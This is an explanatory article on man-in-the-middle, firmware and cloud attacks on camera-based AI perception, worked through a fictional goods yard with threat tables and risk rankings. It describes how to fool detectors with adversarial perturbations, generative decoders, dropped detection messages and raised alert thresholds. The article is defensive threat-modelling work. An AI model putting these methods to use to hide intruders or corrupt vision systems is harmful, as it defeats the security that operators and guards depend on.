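# Man-in-the-middle and firmware-update attacks on AI perception in camera and cloud processing chains

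## How a camera picture reaches a model, and where it can be changed

Man-in-the-middle and firmware-update attacks on AI perception can make a computer-vision system give wrong answers without changing anything in front of the camera. The attacker tampers with the camera's own software, the network that carries the video, the recorder that stores it, or the cloud service that runs a model on it. The *perception chain* is all the hardware and software from the image sensor through the model to whatever acts on the model's answer. A *node* is one machine or program in that chain that receives data, processes it and passes it on.

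This example describes a fictional goods yard, but its numbers are ordinary. The yard has 200 network cameras, each filming 15 frames a second at 1080p (1,920 by 1,080 pixels). A small neural network inside each camera, the *on-camera model*, detects people. When it detects one at night, the yard's recorder uploads a ten-second clip to a cloud service. A larger model there reviews the clip, and if it also detects a person, the service alerts a guard.

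Before compression, a full-colour picture takes 24 bits per pixel. At that size, Fiberroad's *IP Surveillance System Bandwidth* gives 1.49 Gbit/s for 1080p video at 30 frames a second, so the yard's cameras, at half that frame rate, each produce about 746 Mbit/s. Compression reduces this more than 370 times, to about 2 Mbit/s. Video Experts Group's *Recommended Bitrate Settings* gives a range of 1.5 to 2.5 Mbit/s for 1080p in H.264, the older of the two common video formats, and 1 to 2 Mbit/s in the newer H.265. Fortinet's *Bandwidth per camera or live view* gives a higher figure, 2.4 Mbit/s for high quality at only 10 frames a second. The scene affects bandwidth as much as the settings do. According to IPVM's *Video Surveillance Bandwidth Guide*, a busy parking lot routinely needs over 300% more bandwidth than a simple indoor room with the same camera. So 2 Mbit/s is an average, and a jump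 in one camera's traffic is weak evidence of tampering, since a convoy of lorries would also cause one.

All 200 cameras together send about 400 Mbit/s, or 4.3 terabytes a day. A local network and a recorder can handle that, but uploading it all would be expensive, so the yard sends clips instead.

### From the sensor to the guard

On its way to the guard a picture changes form several times, and passes through machines that answer to different people.

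| Step | Form of the data | Who controls the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Image sensor | One brightness value per pixel, behind a colour filter | The camera's maker, through its software |
| Image signal processor | Full-colour frame, about 6.2 MB | The camera's maker; yard staff choose some settings |
| On-camera model | Frame in; boxes and scores out | The camera's maker or the model's supplier |
| Encoder | Compressed video, about 17 kB per frame on average | The camera's maker; yard staff choose the quality |
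| Network link | The same video, cut into packets | Yard IT staff or a contractor; outside the fence, the internet provider |
| Recorder or gateway | Video files and event messages | Yard staff, and the recorder's maker through its software |
| Cloud intake | Ten-second clip, about 2.5 MB | The cloud provider, and anyone who can log in to the yard's account |
| Decoding and resizing | Pixels again, at the model's input size | The cloud provider |
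| Cloud model | Array of numbers in; scores out | The cloud provider or the model's supplier |
| Decision threshold | One score against one fixed number | Whoever has administrator rights in the account |
| Alert | Short message | The cloud provider and the phone network |

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of security research on the cameras of self-driving cars, describes the first steps in detail. The light-sensitive elements of a sensor cannot tell colours apart, so makers lay a grid of colour filters over them, most often the Bayer pattern, which has one red, one blue and two green filters in each block of two by two pixels. A readout circuit turns the measured light into numbers, and the sensor chip may already repair defective pixels or remove some noise. The image signal processor then works out the two missing colours at each pixel from the neighbouring pixels. It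 also reduces the number of bits per pixel, corrects colour and tone, and may crop, scale or compress the result.

In a car, a cable often runs between the sensor and the signal processor. A network camera usually has both in one housing, under one processor. Kintronics' *How the IP Camera Works* says this processor directs the data from the sensor through image processing and compression to memory. The same software therefore controls the picture from the time it is digitized until it leaves the housing, which is the most important fact about the camera for a defender.

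Data also flows back to the camera. Programs further down the chain adjust the sensor's exposure and gain, and network cameras carry control signals over the same Ethernet link as the video, according to Analog Devices' *Advantages of Internet Protocol (IP) Cameras and H.264 Compression*. Someone who can send those commands could darken the picture from the yard's gate camera until it is useless, without editing any frames.

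The encoder saves space by sending a complete picture only occasionally and describing just the changes in between. If a camera records 15 frames per second and sends one of them as a complete picture, an alteration to that picture can carry over into the 14 frames that build on it. The encoder also permanently discards fine detail, so every later node works with an approximation of the signal processor's output. The on-camera model usually gets the frame before this loss.

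The cloud service decodes the clip into frames and shrinks each one to the model's input size, often a few hundred pixels a side. Kühr and colleagues list several attacks that exploit this step, in which the attacker embeds information in the full-size picture that appears only after scaling. A guard who opens the clip at full size would then see a different picture from the one the model scores.

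The cloud model returns a score, say between 0 and 1, and a program raises the alarm when the score is above 0.6. An attacker who raises that threshold to 0.99 suppresses most alerts without changing the pictures or the model.

### How small changes alter an answer

An intruder with control of the picture has crude options. They can replay last night's empty yard, freeze a frame, or paint over the person. A guard who reviews the clip may notice. An *adversarial perturbation* is a subtler change, computed so that the model's answer is wrong while the picture looks normal to a person. Write $x$ for the list of pixel values, $f(x)$ for the model's answer and $\delta$ for the change. Then the attacker wants

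$$f(x+\delta)\neq f(x), \qquad \text{with } |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ caps how far an attack may move any one value in a picture. A colour picture has three values per pixel, and the cap applies to each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, kept $\varepsilon$ at 16 or below, on a scale from 0 to 255, for their photographic experiments, because changes of that size look like slight noise if anyone notices them at all. In their digital tests on 50,000 pictures, a one-step attack that used full knowledge of the classifier roughly halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest values of $\varepsilon$, which started at 2.

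Arithmetic explains a good part of this. Imagine a very simple person detector that works on a greyscale crop of 100 by 100 pixels, so $n = 10{,}000$ values. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds everything up with a constant, and reports a person if the total is above zero:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b.$$

Suppose every weight is either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and a crop that shows a person scores $s = 100$. An attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 2 and raises every pixel with a negative weight by 2, which is less than 1% of a pixel's range. (Assume that no pixel is too close to black or white to change by that much.) Each change lowers the score by only $0.02$, but ten thousand of them lower it by $200$, to $-100$, and the detector reports an empty yard.

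*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule. If the weights on $n$ pixels have an average size $m$, and each pixel can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the best perturbation shifts the weighted total by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

If ordinary noise moves each pixel in the example up or down by 2 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n} = 2$ instead of 200. The same detector can therefore work reliably through rain, dusk and sensor noise but fail when an attacker computes a change of the same size, so good results in bad weather are not evidence that it resists tampering.

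Goodfellow and colleagues measured the effect on a linear model that told handwritten threes from sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They allowed each pixel to change by up to a quarter of its range. This change is visible, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them.

They also argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because these networks behave almost linearly around any given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and instead found significant non-linearity even within a small distance of the input, with more of it in the adversarial direction than in a random one. So the worked example shows how tiny changes can add up, but it probably doesn't fully explain why the yard's neural networks are vulnerable. The experiments measured that vulnerability directly, so it doesn't depend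 on whether the explanation is right.

Most perturbations are computed for one picture. A *universal perturbation* is a fixed change that works on most pictures, so it would suit an intruder who has to alter 15 frames a second and cannot compute a new perturbation for each one. How practical either kind of attack is depends on whether the perturbation survives the encoder and how much the intruder must know about the model.

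Making a model resist altered pictures is still an unsolved problem. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) name several promising methods, chiefly training on adversarial examples. They add that each method reduces accuracy or needs heavy computation, and that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences. Protecting the chain is useful because it can be done before that problem is solved.

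### Hashes, signatures and encrypted connections

In a *man-in-the-middle attack*, someone gets between two nodes and reads or changes what they send each other, while both nodes behave as if they were in direct contact. The person or device in between is the *interceptor*. In the yard, the interceptor might be a small computer in a cabinet by the fence, connected between a camera's cable and the recorder.

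*Firmware* is the software stored in a device that runs its hardware. Makers update it to fix faults or add features. An intruder who gets a camera to accept a false update controls the signal processing, the on-camera model and the encoder.

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length number that a program computes from a file or a frame. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits whatever the size of the input, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Changing one pixel by one step changes the hash, so a perturbation too small for a guard to notice fails a hash comparison just as a crude forgery would. But legitimate resizing and re-encoding also change the hash, and an intruder who can replace both the file and the stored hash can defeat the comparison.

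A *digital signature* makes a swapped hash detectable. The signer combines the hash with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the data and that it is unchanged. The yard could sign firmware updates, model files and the video itself. However, a signature only shows that the data hasn't changed since it was signed, so a camera running hostile firmware can alter pictures first and then sign them with valid signatures.

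An *encrypted connection* protects data while it travels, usually with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures web pages. When a camera connects to a recorder, it checks the recorder's certificate, a signed statement that ties a public key to a name, and the two agree on fresh secret keys. The recorder can also check a certificate from the camera, though many systems leave this out. The two devices then encrypt everything they send and attach a check value to each piece, so that the receiver rejects anything altered on the way. An interceptor who cannot pass the certificate check can still delay or cut the traffic, but cannot read or edit it. This protection ends when the video reaches the recorder, which decrypts it, stores it and opens a separate connection to the cloud. Between the two connections, the recorder's own software has full access to the pictures and can change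 them.

*Integrity* is the property that nobody has changed data or software without permission. It differs from secrecy, which Vassilev and colleagues call data confidentiality and which means protection from unauthorised access and disclosure. A public webcam with signed frames has integrity but no secrecy. Encryption can also keep video secret without protecting its integrity. Under some kinds of encryption, if the sender attaches no check value, an interceptor who can't read the video can still flip a bit in the encrypted data, which flips the same bit in the decrypted video. Integrity matters more for the yard's alarms, since a thief gains more from removing a person from the picture than from watching it.

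NIST's taxonomy also includes the broader term "integrity violation", which covers any attack that makes an AI system misperform against its intended objectives. A sticker on the lens counts under this definition, even if every byte the camera sent arrives intact.

### Attacks on the scene and the lens

In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) printed a pattern of small translucent dots and fixed it over a camera lens. The dots appear as faint blurs in every frame, which makes the pattern a universal perturbation. They made a classifier give the attackers' chosen wrong answer about half of the time. The optics severely limit the attacker, because a dot on a lens can produce only a soft blur, not the pixel-by-pixel pattern of the worked example.

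Light can have a similar effect from a distance. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) aimed a projector at the camera so that reflections between the lens elements placed a pattern over an object in the picture. The attacker had no access to the camera's hardware, firmware or images. The success rate reached 100% at short range but dropped sharply further away, because fewer of the projector's pixels entered the lens.

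*Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes EvilEye, an attack that replaces the sticker with a transparent display mounted in front of the lens. A second sensor detects which object is coming into view, and the display shows a perturbation prepared for that object, so that the model classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Han, Chan and colleagues call this an optical man-in-the-middle attack. The term is reasonable, since the display sits between the scene and the camera, but the problem differs from the one in the goods yard because EvilEye alters the light before any node has received data.

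If an uncompromised camera signed each picture as it left the sensor, any change made later in the chain would break the signature. The sticker, the projector and the transparent display would not break it, because they alter the light before it reaches the sensor, and the camera would be signing an accurate record of that light. Man and colleagues likewise note that attacks of this type bypass cryptographic authentication and access control. Encryption and signed updates do not stop them either. The remedies are clean lenses, tamper detection, overlapping cameras and more robust models.

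### The link, the firmware and the cloud

That leaves three ways into the chain. The first is the *link*, any connection between two nodes, such as camera to recorder or recorder to cloud. An interceptor on the yard's network cannot change what the on-camera model receives, because that model has already run by the time data crosses the network. The interceptor can still alter the clip sent to the cloud model and the event message that triggers the upload, unless they are protected.

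*Firmware* gives an intruder an earlier position in the chain. In a camera, it controls the picture, the on-camera model and any signature the camera makes. In the recorder, it controls stored video from all 200 cameras and the decision to upload. The yard's recorder uploads a clip only after an on-camera detection, so false firmware that drops detections also keeps those clips from reaching the larger model. The larger model can therefore correct false alarms but not missed detections.

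In the *cloud*, one stolen password, replaced model file or edited threshold affects every camera at once. Depending on the product, the cloud account may also send settings and updates to the cameras.

Of the 42 security papers that Kühr and colleagues reviewed, 29 deal with the physical scene or the sensor. They found that attacks further along the chain generally do more damage but are often harder to carry out, because the attacker first has to break in somewhere. They gave their lowest risk rating to one attack that injected false images on the wire between camera and processor, because it needed custom equipment, several experts and access within ten centimetres. Those ratings are for cars, whose pictures mostly stay on board, and the review left out attacks that depend on stored images. The yard keeps its video on a recorder and sends clips across the internet, which gives an intruder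 more places to break in, so a low rating for a car is weak evidence that the yard is at low risk.

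## Writing the threat model: who could interfere, from where, and what they would gain

The goods yard can't use risk ratings meant for cars, so its staff need their own *threat model*, a written statement of who the attacker is, what they can reach, what they know and what they want. It helps them decide, for example, whether to start by encrypting the cameras' video or by adding a second check to the cloud login. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) calls for threat models that are precise and take the attacker's costs into account.

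### The procedure

Staff start by listing every node and link between the lens and the guard's phone. They then add the routes that carry no pictures, such as those for control commands to the cameras and managers' logins to the cloud account from home. They also list the *update path*, which is everything between a developer's build machine and the new firmware or model running on the device, although only the end of it is visible at the yard.

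For each item on the list, staff write down the access an intruder would need. In the yard, this means physical access to the equipment, a connection to the same network, a position at a supplier, or a login to the cloud account. It helps to name the people who already have each kind of access. A maintenance contractor with a key to the fence cabinets can already open them, while a stranger would have to break a lock.

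An older approach, in *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018), starts with four parties who could turn hostile: the cloud platform, the supplier of the model or data, the hardware manufacturer and the user. There are 15 ways to distrust at least one of the four ($2^4-1$), and the paper counts each as a possible threat model. The yard depends on at least six outside parties: the makers of the cameras and the recorder, the model supplier, the IT contractor, the internet provider and the cloud provider. Six parties give 63 combinations, which is too many to work through. It is more useful to choose two or three plausible attackers and ask what each could reach.

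A threat model also covers the knowledge the intruder needs. Researchers call an attack *white-box* if the attacker knows the model's internals, and *black-box* if they can see at most its outputs. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, add that a defender may also limit how many times a black-box attacker can query the model. In a perception chain, knowledge of the installation often matters more than access to the model: which camera covers which gate, when the guard makes rounds, and what a detection message looks like. An insider has this knowledge even if they know nothing about neural networks.

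The intruder's goal is usually to hide an object, invent one, relabel one or replay old footage. Replay is a way of hiding something, but it is listed separately because it also falsifies the recording that the police would later ask for. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers who need one specific error from those who can use any error. A thief needs the model to miss a person at a particular gate. Someone who wants to wear the guards down with false alarms can use any false detection on any camera, which is easier to cause.

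Finally, staff note what traces each intrusion would leave, so they know what to monitor. If they can't identify any for an entry, the yard would learn of that intrusion only when a container went missing. They should also check which device records each trace, since hostile firmware on a camera can falsify that camera's log.

### The table for the goods yard

Suppose that video crosses the yard's network unencrypted, the cloud account requires only a password, and the cameras install only firmware signed by their maker. The recorder connects to the cloud over TLS.

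| Where the intruder gets in | Access needed | Knowledge needed | What they could do | What it would leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable from one camera to the recorder | Key to a fence cabinet | Camera positions; format of detection messages | Hide a person by dropping messages; replay old footage | Short break in the connection; an extra device in the cabinet |
| Elsewhere on the yard's network | A connected laptop and a camera password | The camera's settings | Hide a person by darkening the picture | Login and settings change in the log; a visibly bad picture |
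| Firmware of one camera | Camera password, and a way past the signature check | How the firmware works | All four goals, before the on-camera model runs | A restart; a different firmware hash, unless the camera reports a false one |
| Camera maker's update path | A position at the supplier | The maker's build and signing process | All four goals, on all 200 cameras | A validly signed update, which yard staff would have no reason to doubt |
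| Recorder | Yard network and an administrator's login | The recorder's settings | Hide people by withholding clips; replay footage in the archive | Login record; fewer uploads than detections |
| Connection from recorder to cloud | A position on the internet route, and a certificate the recorder accepts | The cloud model, for a subtle change | Hide or relabel an object in a clip | Certificate warnings; failed uploads |
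| Cloud account | One password | The settings page | Hide people by raising the threshold; invent alarms by lowering it | Entry in the account's log |
| Cloud model file | Permission to replace files at the provider or supplier | The model's format and training | Hide or relabel chosen objects | A new file hash; changed results on test clips |

Most ways to hide a person require no knowledge of machine learning. The entries also vary in how many cameras they affect, from one to all 200.

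### Ranking the entries

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, offer a method for turning such a list into a ranking. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire with one named attacker in mind, such as an employee or a customer. For each attack on a prepared list, the program multiplies scores between 0 and 1 for all the conditions the attack requires, so an attack with many demanding conditions scores low. It then rescales the result to give a feasibility, estimates a success rate from published experiments on similar systems, and multiplies both by the impact on the owner. In simplified form,

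$$\text{risk} = 10 \times \text{feasibility} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{impact}.$$

Some attacks work both digitally and through the physical scene. FRAME computes a likelihood $L$ for each version, and combines them as

$$L = 1-(1-L_{\text{digital}})(1-L_{\text{physical}}),$$

so likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.6 overall. It also sets the risk to zero when an essential condition is missing. If an attacker sees only yes-or-no decisions, for instance, an attack that relies on reading the model's scores is impossible rather than merely difficult.

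The six entries below apply the simplified formula to thieves who have paid a contractor for a cabinet key. The numbers are illustrative judgements, not measurements.

| Entry | Feasibility | Success rate | Impact | Risk | Risk if the cloud login needs a second factor | Risk if the thieves need only one camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud account: raise the threshold | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
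| Recorder: withhold clips | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Camera cable: drop messages and replay footage | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Firmware of one camera | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Camera cable: add a perturbation to the clip | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Camera maker's update path | 0.02 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, cuts the feasibility of the cloud attack from 0.6 to 0.1. The recorder then becomes the yard's largest risk, and the cloud account drops to third place. The last column uses the password-only login again but changes the thieves' goal. If a single camera covers the gate they plan to use, the interceptor in the cabinet is as useful to them as control of the whole yard, and its entry rises from third place to second.

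The risk also depends on the attacker. For an intelligence service, the feasibility of attacking through the maker's update path might be 0.3, which would raise the risk from 0.2 to 2.4. It is therefore better to fill in one table per attacker than to average across attackers.

These scores are less precise than they look, so the ranking should be checked against errors in them. Halving the cloud attack's feasibility would make its risk equal to the recorder's, so the order of those two is uncertain. The perturbation's rank is more secure. Even if the interceptor knew the cloud model as well as the yard's layout (feasibility 0.5) and the perturbation never failed, its risk would be 2.0, still below the recorder's.

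Shapira and colleagues show a similar reordering in a system that ranks customer reviews for an online shop. The largest risk, scored at 5.984, was an attacker who submits variations of a review and watches where each one appears. Simulated retraining on adversarial examples cut this attack's success rate to 30% and its risk score to 1.795, which moved it to fourth place. An attack that slows the system down, scored at 2.849, then became the largest risk because retraining does nothing against it.

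The evidence that FRAME ranks risks correctly is encouraging but weak. Three experts rated its overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 across six real systems. However, they and the systems' developers reviewed FRAME's rankings without first writing their own, which made agreement more likely. A language model extracted the published success rates, and its average accuracy was 0.8 in a manual check of 50 records. None of the six systems was a surveillance-camera chain. FRAME's list also contains only attacks on machine learning, so it would probably score the perturbed clip in the yard but miss the raised threshold, which is a much larger risk.

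Carmakers can also rate access using exploitability scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which run from 0.12 (very low) to 3.89 (high). The industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, permits this, according to *Safeguarding Connected Autonomous Vehicle Communication* (Aledhari, Razzak and colleagues, 2025). The scores could replace the guesses in the feasibility column where attackers get in through a known software flaw, but they don't help rate access through a bribed contractor.

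### How published threat models compare

Research on adversarial perturbations often assumes that the attacker already has access to the image pipeline. Khalid and colleagues gave their attacker the images "right after the camera", where a small perturbation made a traffic-sign classifier classify a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. *Elytra* (Neddo, Atindama and colleagues, 2025), a paper on patching vision models against such attacks, makes much the same assumption seven years later. It considers "injection attacks", which someone inserts into the digital pipeline. Its threat model defines the permitted changes to an image mathematically and lets the attacker choose the worst of them.

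That is a reasonable way to test a defence, since a model that withstands the worst case will also withstand a less skilled attacker. But the resulting success rates apply only once the intruder is in, and are easy to misread as the overall risk. If an attack then works 90% of the time, and the intruder has a 1% chance of getting in, the overall chance of success is 0.9%. The yard's staff have to supply their own estimate of the chance that an intruder gets in.

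Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, pay much more attention to access. They distinguish physical access to the scene or sensors, remote access to signals and messages, and privileged access to stored data, models, software and settings. They then examine eight kinds of attack:

- corrupting the training data
- stealing data
- copying the model
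- altering the model's logic
- finding out whether a particular example was in the training data
- reading secrets from side effects such as timing or power use
- evasion, which means fooling the model with altered inputs
- man-in-the-middle attacks

In that hierarchy, evasion and many man-in-the-middle attacks need only low to medium capability. Copying a model takes repeated remote queries. Corrupting training data or a model's logic generally takes privileged access, but an attacker can reuse a compromised model across many vehicles. Similarly, the intrusions that reach all 200 cameras in the yard need a login or a position at a supplier.

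Gupta and Passerone's rating of man-in-the-middle attacks can be reconciled with the low risk that Kühr and colleagues gave to injecting images on a car's internal camera wire. Gupta and Passerone are considering exposed communication interfaces, whereas the camera wire is behind the car's bodywork. A cabinet by a fence is closer to the exposed case.

Two of their choices don't suit the yard. They list man-in-the-middle attacks as a threat to secrecy and integrity but not availability, although the yard's interceptor does most of the damage by dropping messages. They also have no separate category for camera firmware, which falls between privileged access and altered logic.

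Gupta and Passerone conclude that the inputs are the most exposed part of a vehicle's vision system, because anyone can put up a printed sign or patch. Yet Aledhari and colleagues cite an industry report in which at least 80% of attacks on connected vehicles were remote, with servers, keyless entry and mobile apps among the most common ways in. Those figures cover whole vehicles rather than cameras specifically, but they suggest that the attacks criminals carry out can be quite different from the ones that are easiest in principle.

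The published system closest to the goods yard detects fire and smoke with network cameras and YOLO v10, a fast object-detection model. *Analysis of OpenCV Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists its weak points. The usual protocol for streaming video from such cameras doesn't encrypt by default, and many installations use the factory password or none. Someone on the local network can therefore intercept and alter the stream, or replace live video with old footage. The paper also warns of tampered model files, and cites an analysis of one consumer camera that found five vulnerabilities, including built-in passwords and a failure to check firmware for changes.

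This list is a good source of rows for the yard's table, but not of entries for its feasibility column. The experiments with YOLO v10 measured how well the system detects fire and smoke, while the security analysis gives examples of vulnerable code and ways to improve it. The analysis shows that these weaknesses exist in real products, but it doesn't measure how often intruders use them against a model.

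### Where NIST and MITRE ATLAS put these attacks

Two public catalogues provide standard names for attacks, which help a yard compare suppliers or report an incident. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An interceptor who perturbs a clip carries out an *evasion* attack, because the model is already in use and the attacker controls only its input. Someone who replaces the cloud model with a doctored version carries out *model poisoning*. A raised threshold or a dropped message has no natural place in the taxonomy, because neither attacks the learning or the model's input. Both are ordinary computer intrusions that end in what NIST calls an integrity violation or a loss of availability. Shapira and colleagues point out that the taxonomy leaves system owners to decide which risks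 come first.

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the US non-profit MITRE, describes an attack step by step instead. It records *tactics*, the attacker's aim at each stage, and *techniques*, the ways of achieving it. The perturbed clip would therefore appear as a sequence of getting into the network, learning about the model, preparing the altered picture and evading the model. This helps the yard because a defender can stop the attack at any step, and the early steps are usually easier to stop than the last one.

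ATLAS also collects case studies. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, taken mainly from this collection, and gives several reasons why a case may pose little risk. In some cases, the attack wouldn't achieve anything a real attacker wanted. In others, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it isn't clear who else would bother. A case study is therefore evidence that an attack is possible, but the yard still needs to ask who would gain from it.

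### Would an intruder bother with perturbations?

An intruder who controls the chain can blank the picture, replay last night's footage or drop the alert. At the goods yard, they would therefore have little reason to compute a perturbation in most cases.

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that most papers on defences studied a game with rules that no real attacker has to follow. If an attacker can reach the goal more easily without making the model mislabel anything, that is a sign the game has missed something important about the system's security.

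Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit. The most restricted attacker receives a picture and may change it only in ways a person can't detect, even when comparing it with the original. Others must preserve the content, submit something that looks like a real input, or include some required content. The least restricted can submit anything. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of people who illegally stream a boxing match and crop the video or film a television screen to escape automatic detection. The viewers don't mind because they can still see the fight.

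An interceptor in the yard rarely faces the strictest rule, which limits the change to each pixel to a tiny $\varepsilon$. The altered clip replaces the original, so the guard has nothing to compare it with. It only needs to look like an ordinary night in the yard, and only if someone opens it. Most intruders elsewhere in the chain don't face the pixel limit either.

What is known about real attackers points the same way. Apruzzese and colleagues report abundant evidence that they use simple tactics against systems based on machine learning. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, cites their work for the point that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. (Gradients are the calculations that show which way to change each input value, and they require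 detailed knowledge of a model.)

This evidence is limited, partly because Apruzzese and colleagues drew case studies from phishing websites, not cameras. A subtle perturbation would also be hard to notice afterwards, because to the victim it looks as if the model simply missed someone. And *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best, so real attackers may use adversarial inputs even if they don't use gradients.

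A perturbation can be worthwhile when people watch the video, when tamper checks detect crude changes, or when an intruder wants to stay for months. These are the usual replies to the objection, but each applies under narrower conditions than it first seems to.

A perturbation that hides a thief from the model leaves him visible to anyone watching. It helps only if nobody looks at the right moment, and even then he is still on the recording, whereas replayed footage would have removed him from the archive as well. A perturbation is more useful to an attacker when the error isn't obvious to a person. If the yard's gate camera reads number plates, an interceptor might make the model read an 8 as a 3. A guard would see a real lorry arriving at the expected time and have no reason to check the plate in the log.

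If tamper checks examine what the picture looks like, an intruder is more likely to escape detection by perturbing the picture slightly than by replacing it. Software that warns of black, frozen or repeated frames would catch a blank picture or a crude replay but miss a slightly perturbed live picture. Hashes and signatures give the intruder no such advantage, since they treat small and large changes alike.

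An intruder who wants to keep access to the system has good reason to avoid disabling a camera, which brings a technician, or replaying old footage, which soon shows the wrong weather or a lorry that left yesterday. One simple way to avoid notice is to drop one camera's detection messages between two and three in the morning, which leaves the live picture untouched and requires no machine learning.

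A perturbation becomes much more useful when the intruder can alter the video but not the detection results. Suppose the yard's cameras signed and numbered their detection messages but sent the video unprotected. If the intruder dropped a message, it would leave a gap in the numbers, and the recorder would still upload a clip. The intruder could then keep the cloud model from raising an alert only by altering that clip. Replaying an empty scene might still be enough, unless the service compared the clip with the camera's signed report of where it had detected a person.

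Even then, the intruder has to fool a model they probably can't inspect. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that researchers have reported success rates over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but argues that common mistakes inflated such results and that the attacks are less effective against real cloud services. The intruder also sees only whether the guard receives an alert, so each failed attempt could bring the guard to the fence.

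For these reasons, the perturbed clip belongs near the bottom of the yard's ranking. It would move up if the yard began to rely on number plates, or if it protected the detection messages but not the video. In the second case, staff could remove the new risk by signing the video too. If the signature covered the time of recording, it would also stop the interceptor from passing off old footage as new.

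## Judging the risk on the link between one camera and its model

In the goods yard, an interceptor on a camera's cable is too late to fool the on-camera model, which has already analysed each picture before it is sent. In many other systems, pictures travel over a link before a model analyses them. Cars send pictures from their cameras to a central computer, robots often read a USB camera, and some recorders run detection for cheap cameras that have no model of their own. If the yard installed one of these cheap cameras at its main gate and ran the detector in the recorder, an interceptor on that camera's cable could alter every picture before any model analysed it.

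An interceptor would have to work fast. At 15 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 67 milliseconds, and the interceptor must decompress, alter and recompress each one. Because each frame is new, a perturbation computed for one may fail on the next. The interceptor also can't safely test pictures on the model beforehand, since each trial could raise an alarm.

### Computing a perturbation for each frame

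An interceptor with full knowledge of the model can use its gradients to change every pixel in one step, an attack called the fast gradient sign method. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, repeats the calculation in many smaller steps.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) ran both attacks on a small robot car that steers by camera. Its neural network has 33 milliseconds to look at the lower half of each frame and predict a point on the track to steer towards. In each of ten runs per attack, the car drove normally for five seconds and was then attacked for eight. The one-step attack increased processing time by 24% and cut the frame rate by 21%. The ten-step attack altered only every third frame, but it increased processing time by 3,360% and cut the frame rate by more than two thirds. An interceptor with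 a separate computer wouldn't slow the car's computer, but the altered frames would still arrive late.

Both attacks also disturbed the steering, raising the average deviation from 0.018 in normal driving to 0.27 under the one-step attack and 0.42 under the ten-step attack. These results probably overstate what a hidden attack could do. The attacks could change a pixel value by up to about 57 on the 0-to-255 scale, whereas Kurakin and colleagues stayed at 16 or below to keep their changes inconspicuous. The ten-step attack also started from random noise across its whole permitted range, and its steps could then move each value by only a tenth of that limit. Plain noise may therefore explain a good part of its effect. The steering deviated by 0.20 when the researchers added only noise to the pictures.

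### Training a network to alter the pictures

In *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks against Machine Learning Classifiers via Malicious Generative Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network in advance to alter ordinary pictures so that a classifier mislabels them. The training is slow, but the trained network can then alter each picture in a single pass, without using the classifier's output.

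The network is a variational autoencoder, which has two parts. An encoder reduces a picture to a short list of numbers, called a *latent representation*, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. In these experiments, the list had 10 numbers for a handwritten digit and 128 for a small colour photograph. The researchers first trained both parts to reproduce pictures faithfully. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder further to minimise

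$$c\,L_{\text{adv}}+\lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert_2 .$$

Here $x$ is the original picture and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt one, so the second term measures how much the picture has changed. The term $L_{\text{adv}}$ measures how far the classifier is from giving the attacker's chosen answer, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose the attacker wants a dog classified as a cat, and the classifier's raw scores are 5 for "dog" and 2 for "cat". Then $L_{\text{adv}}$ is 3, and training lowers it until the "cat" score matches the "dog" score.

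Some systems already contain an encoder, for example to compress sensor data, so Wang and colleagues also considered an attacker who replaces only the decoder. Such an attacker may know the internals of the encoder, the classifier, both or neither. The table gives the average success rate of ten decoders, each trained to force a different answer.

| Internals the attacker knows | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small colour photographs (CIFAR10) |
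|---|---|---|
| Classifier and encoder | 97.6% | 99.6% |
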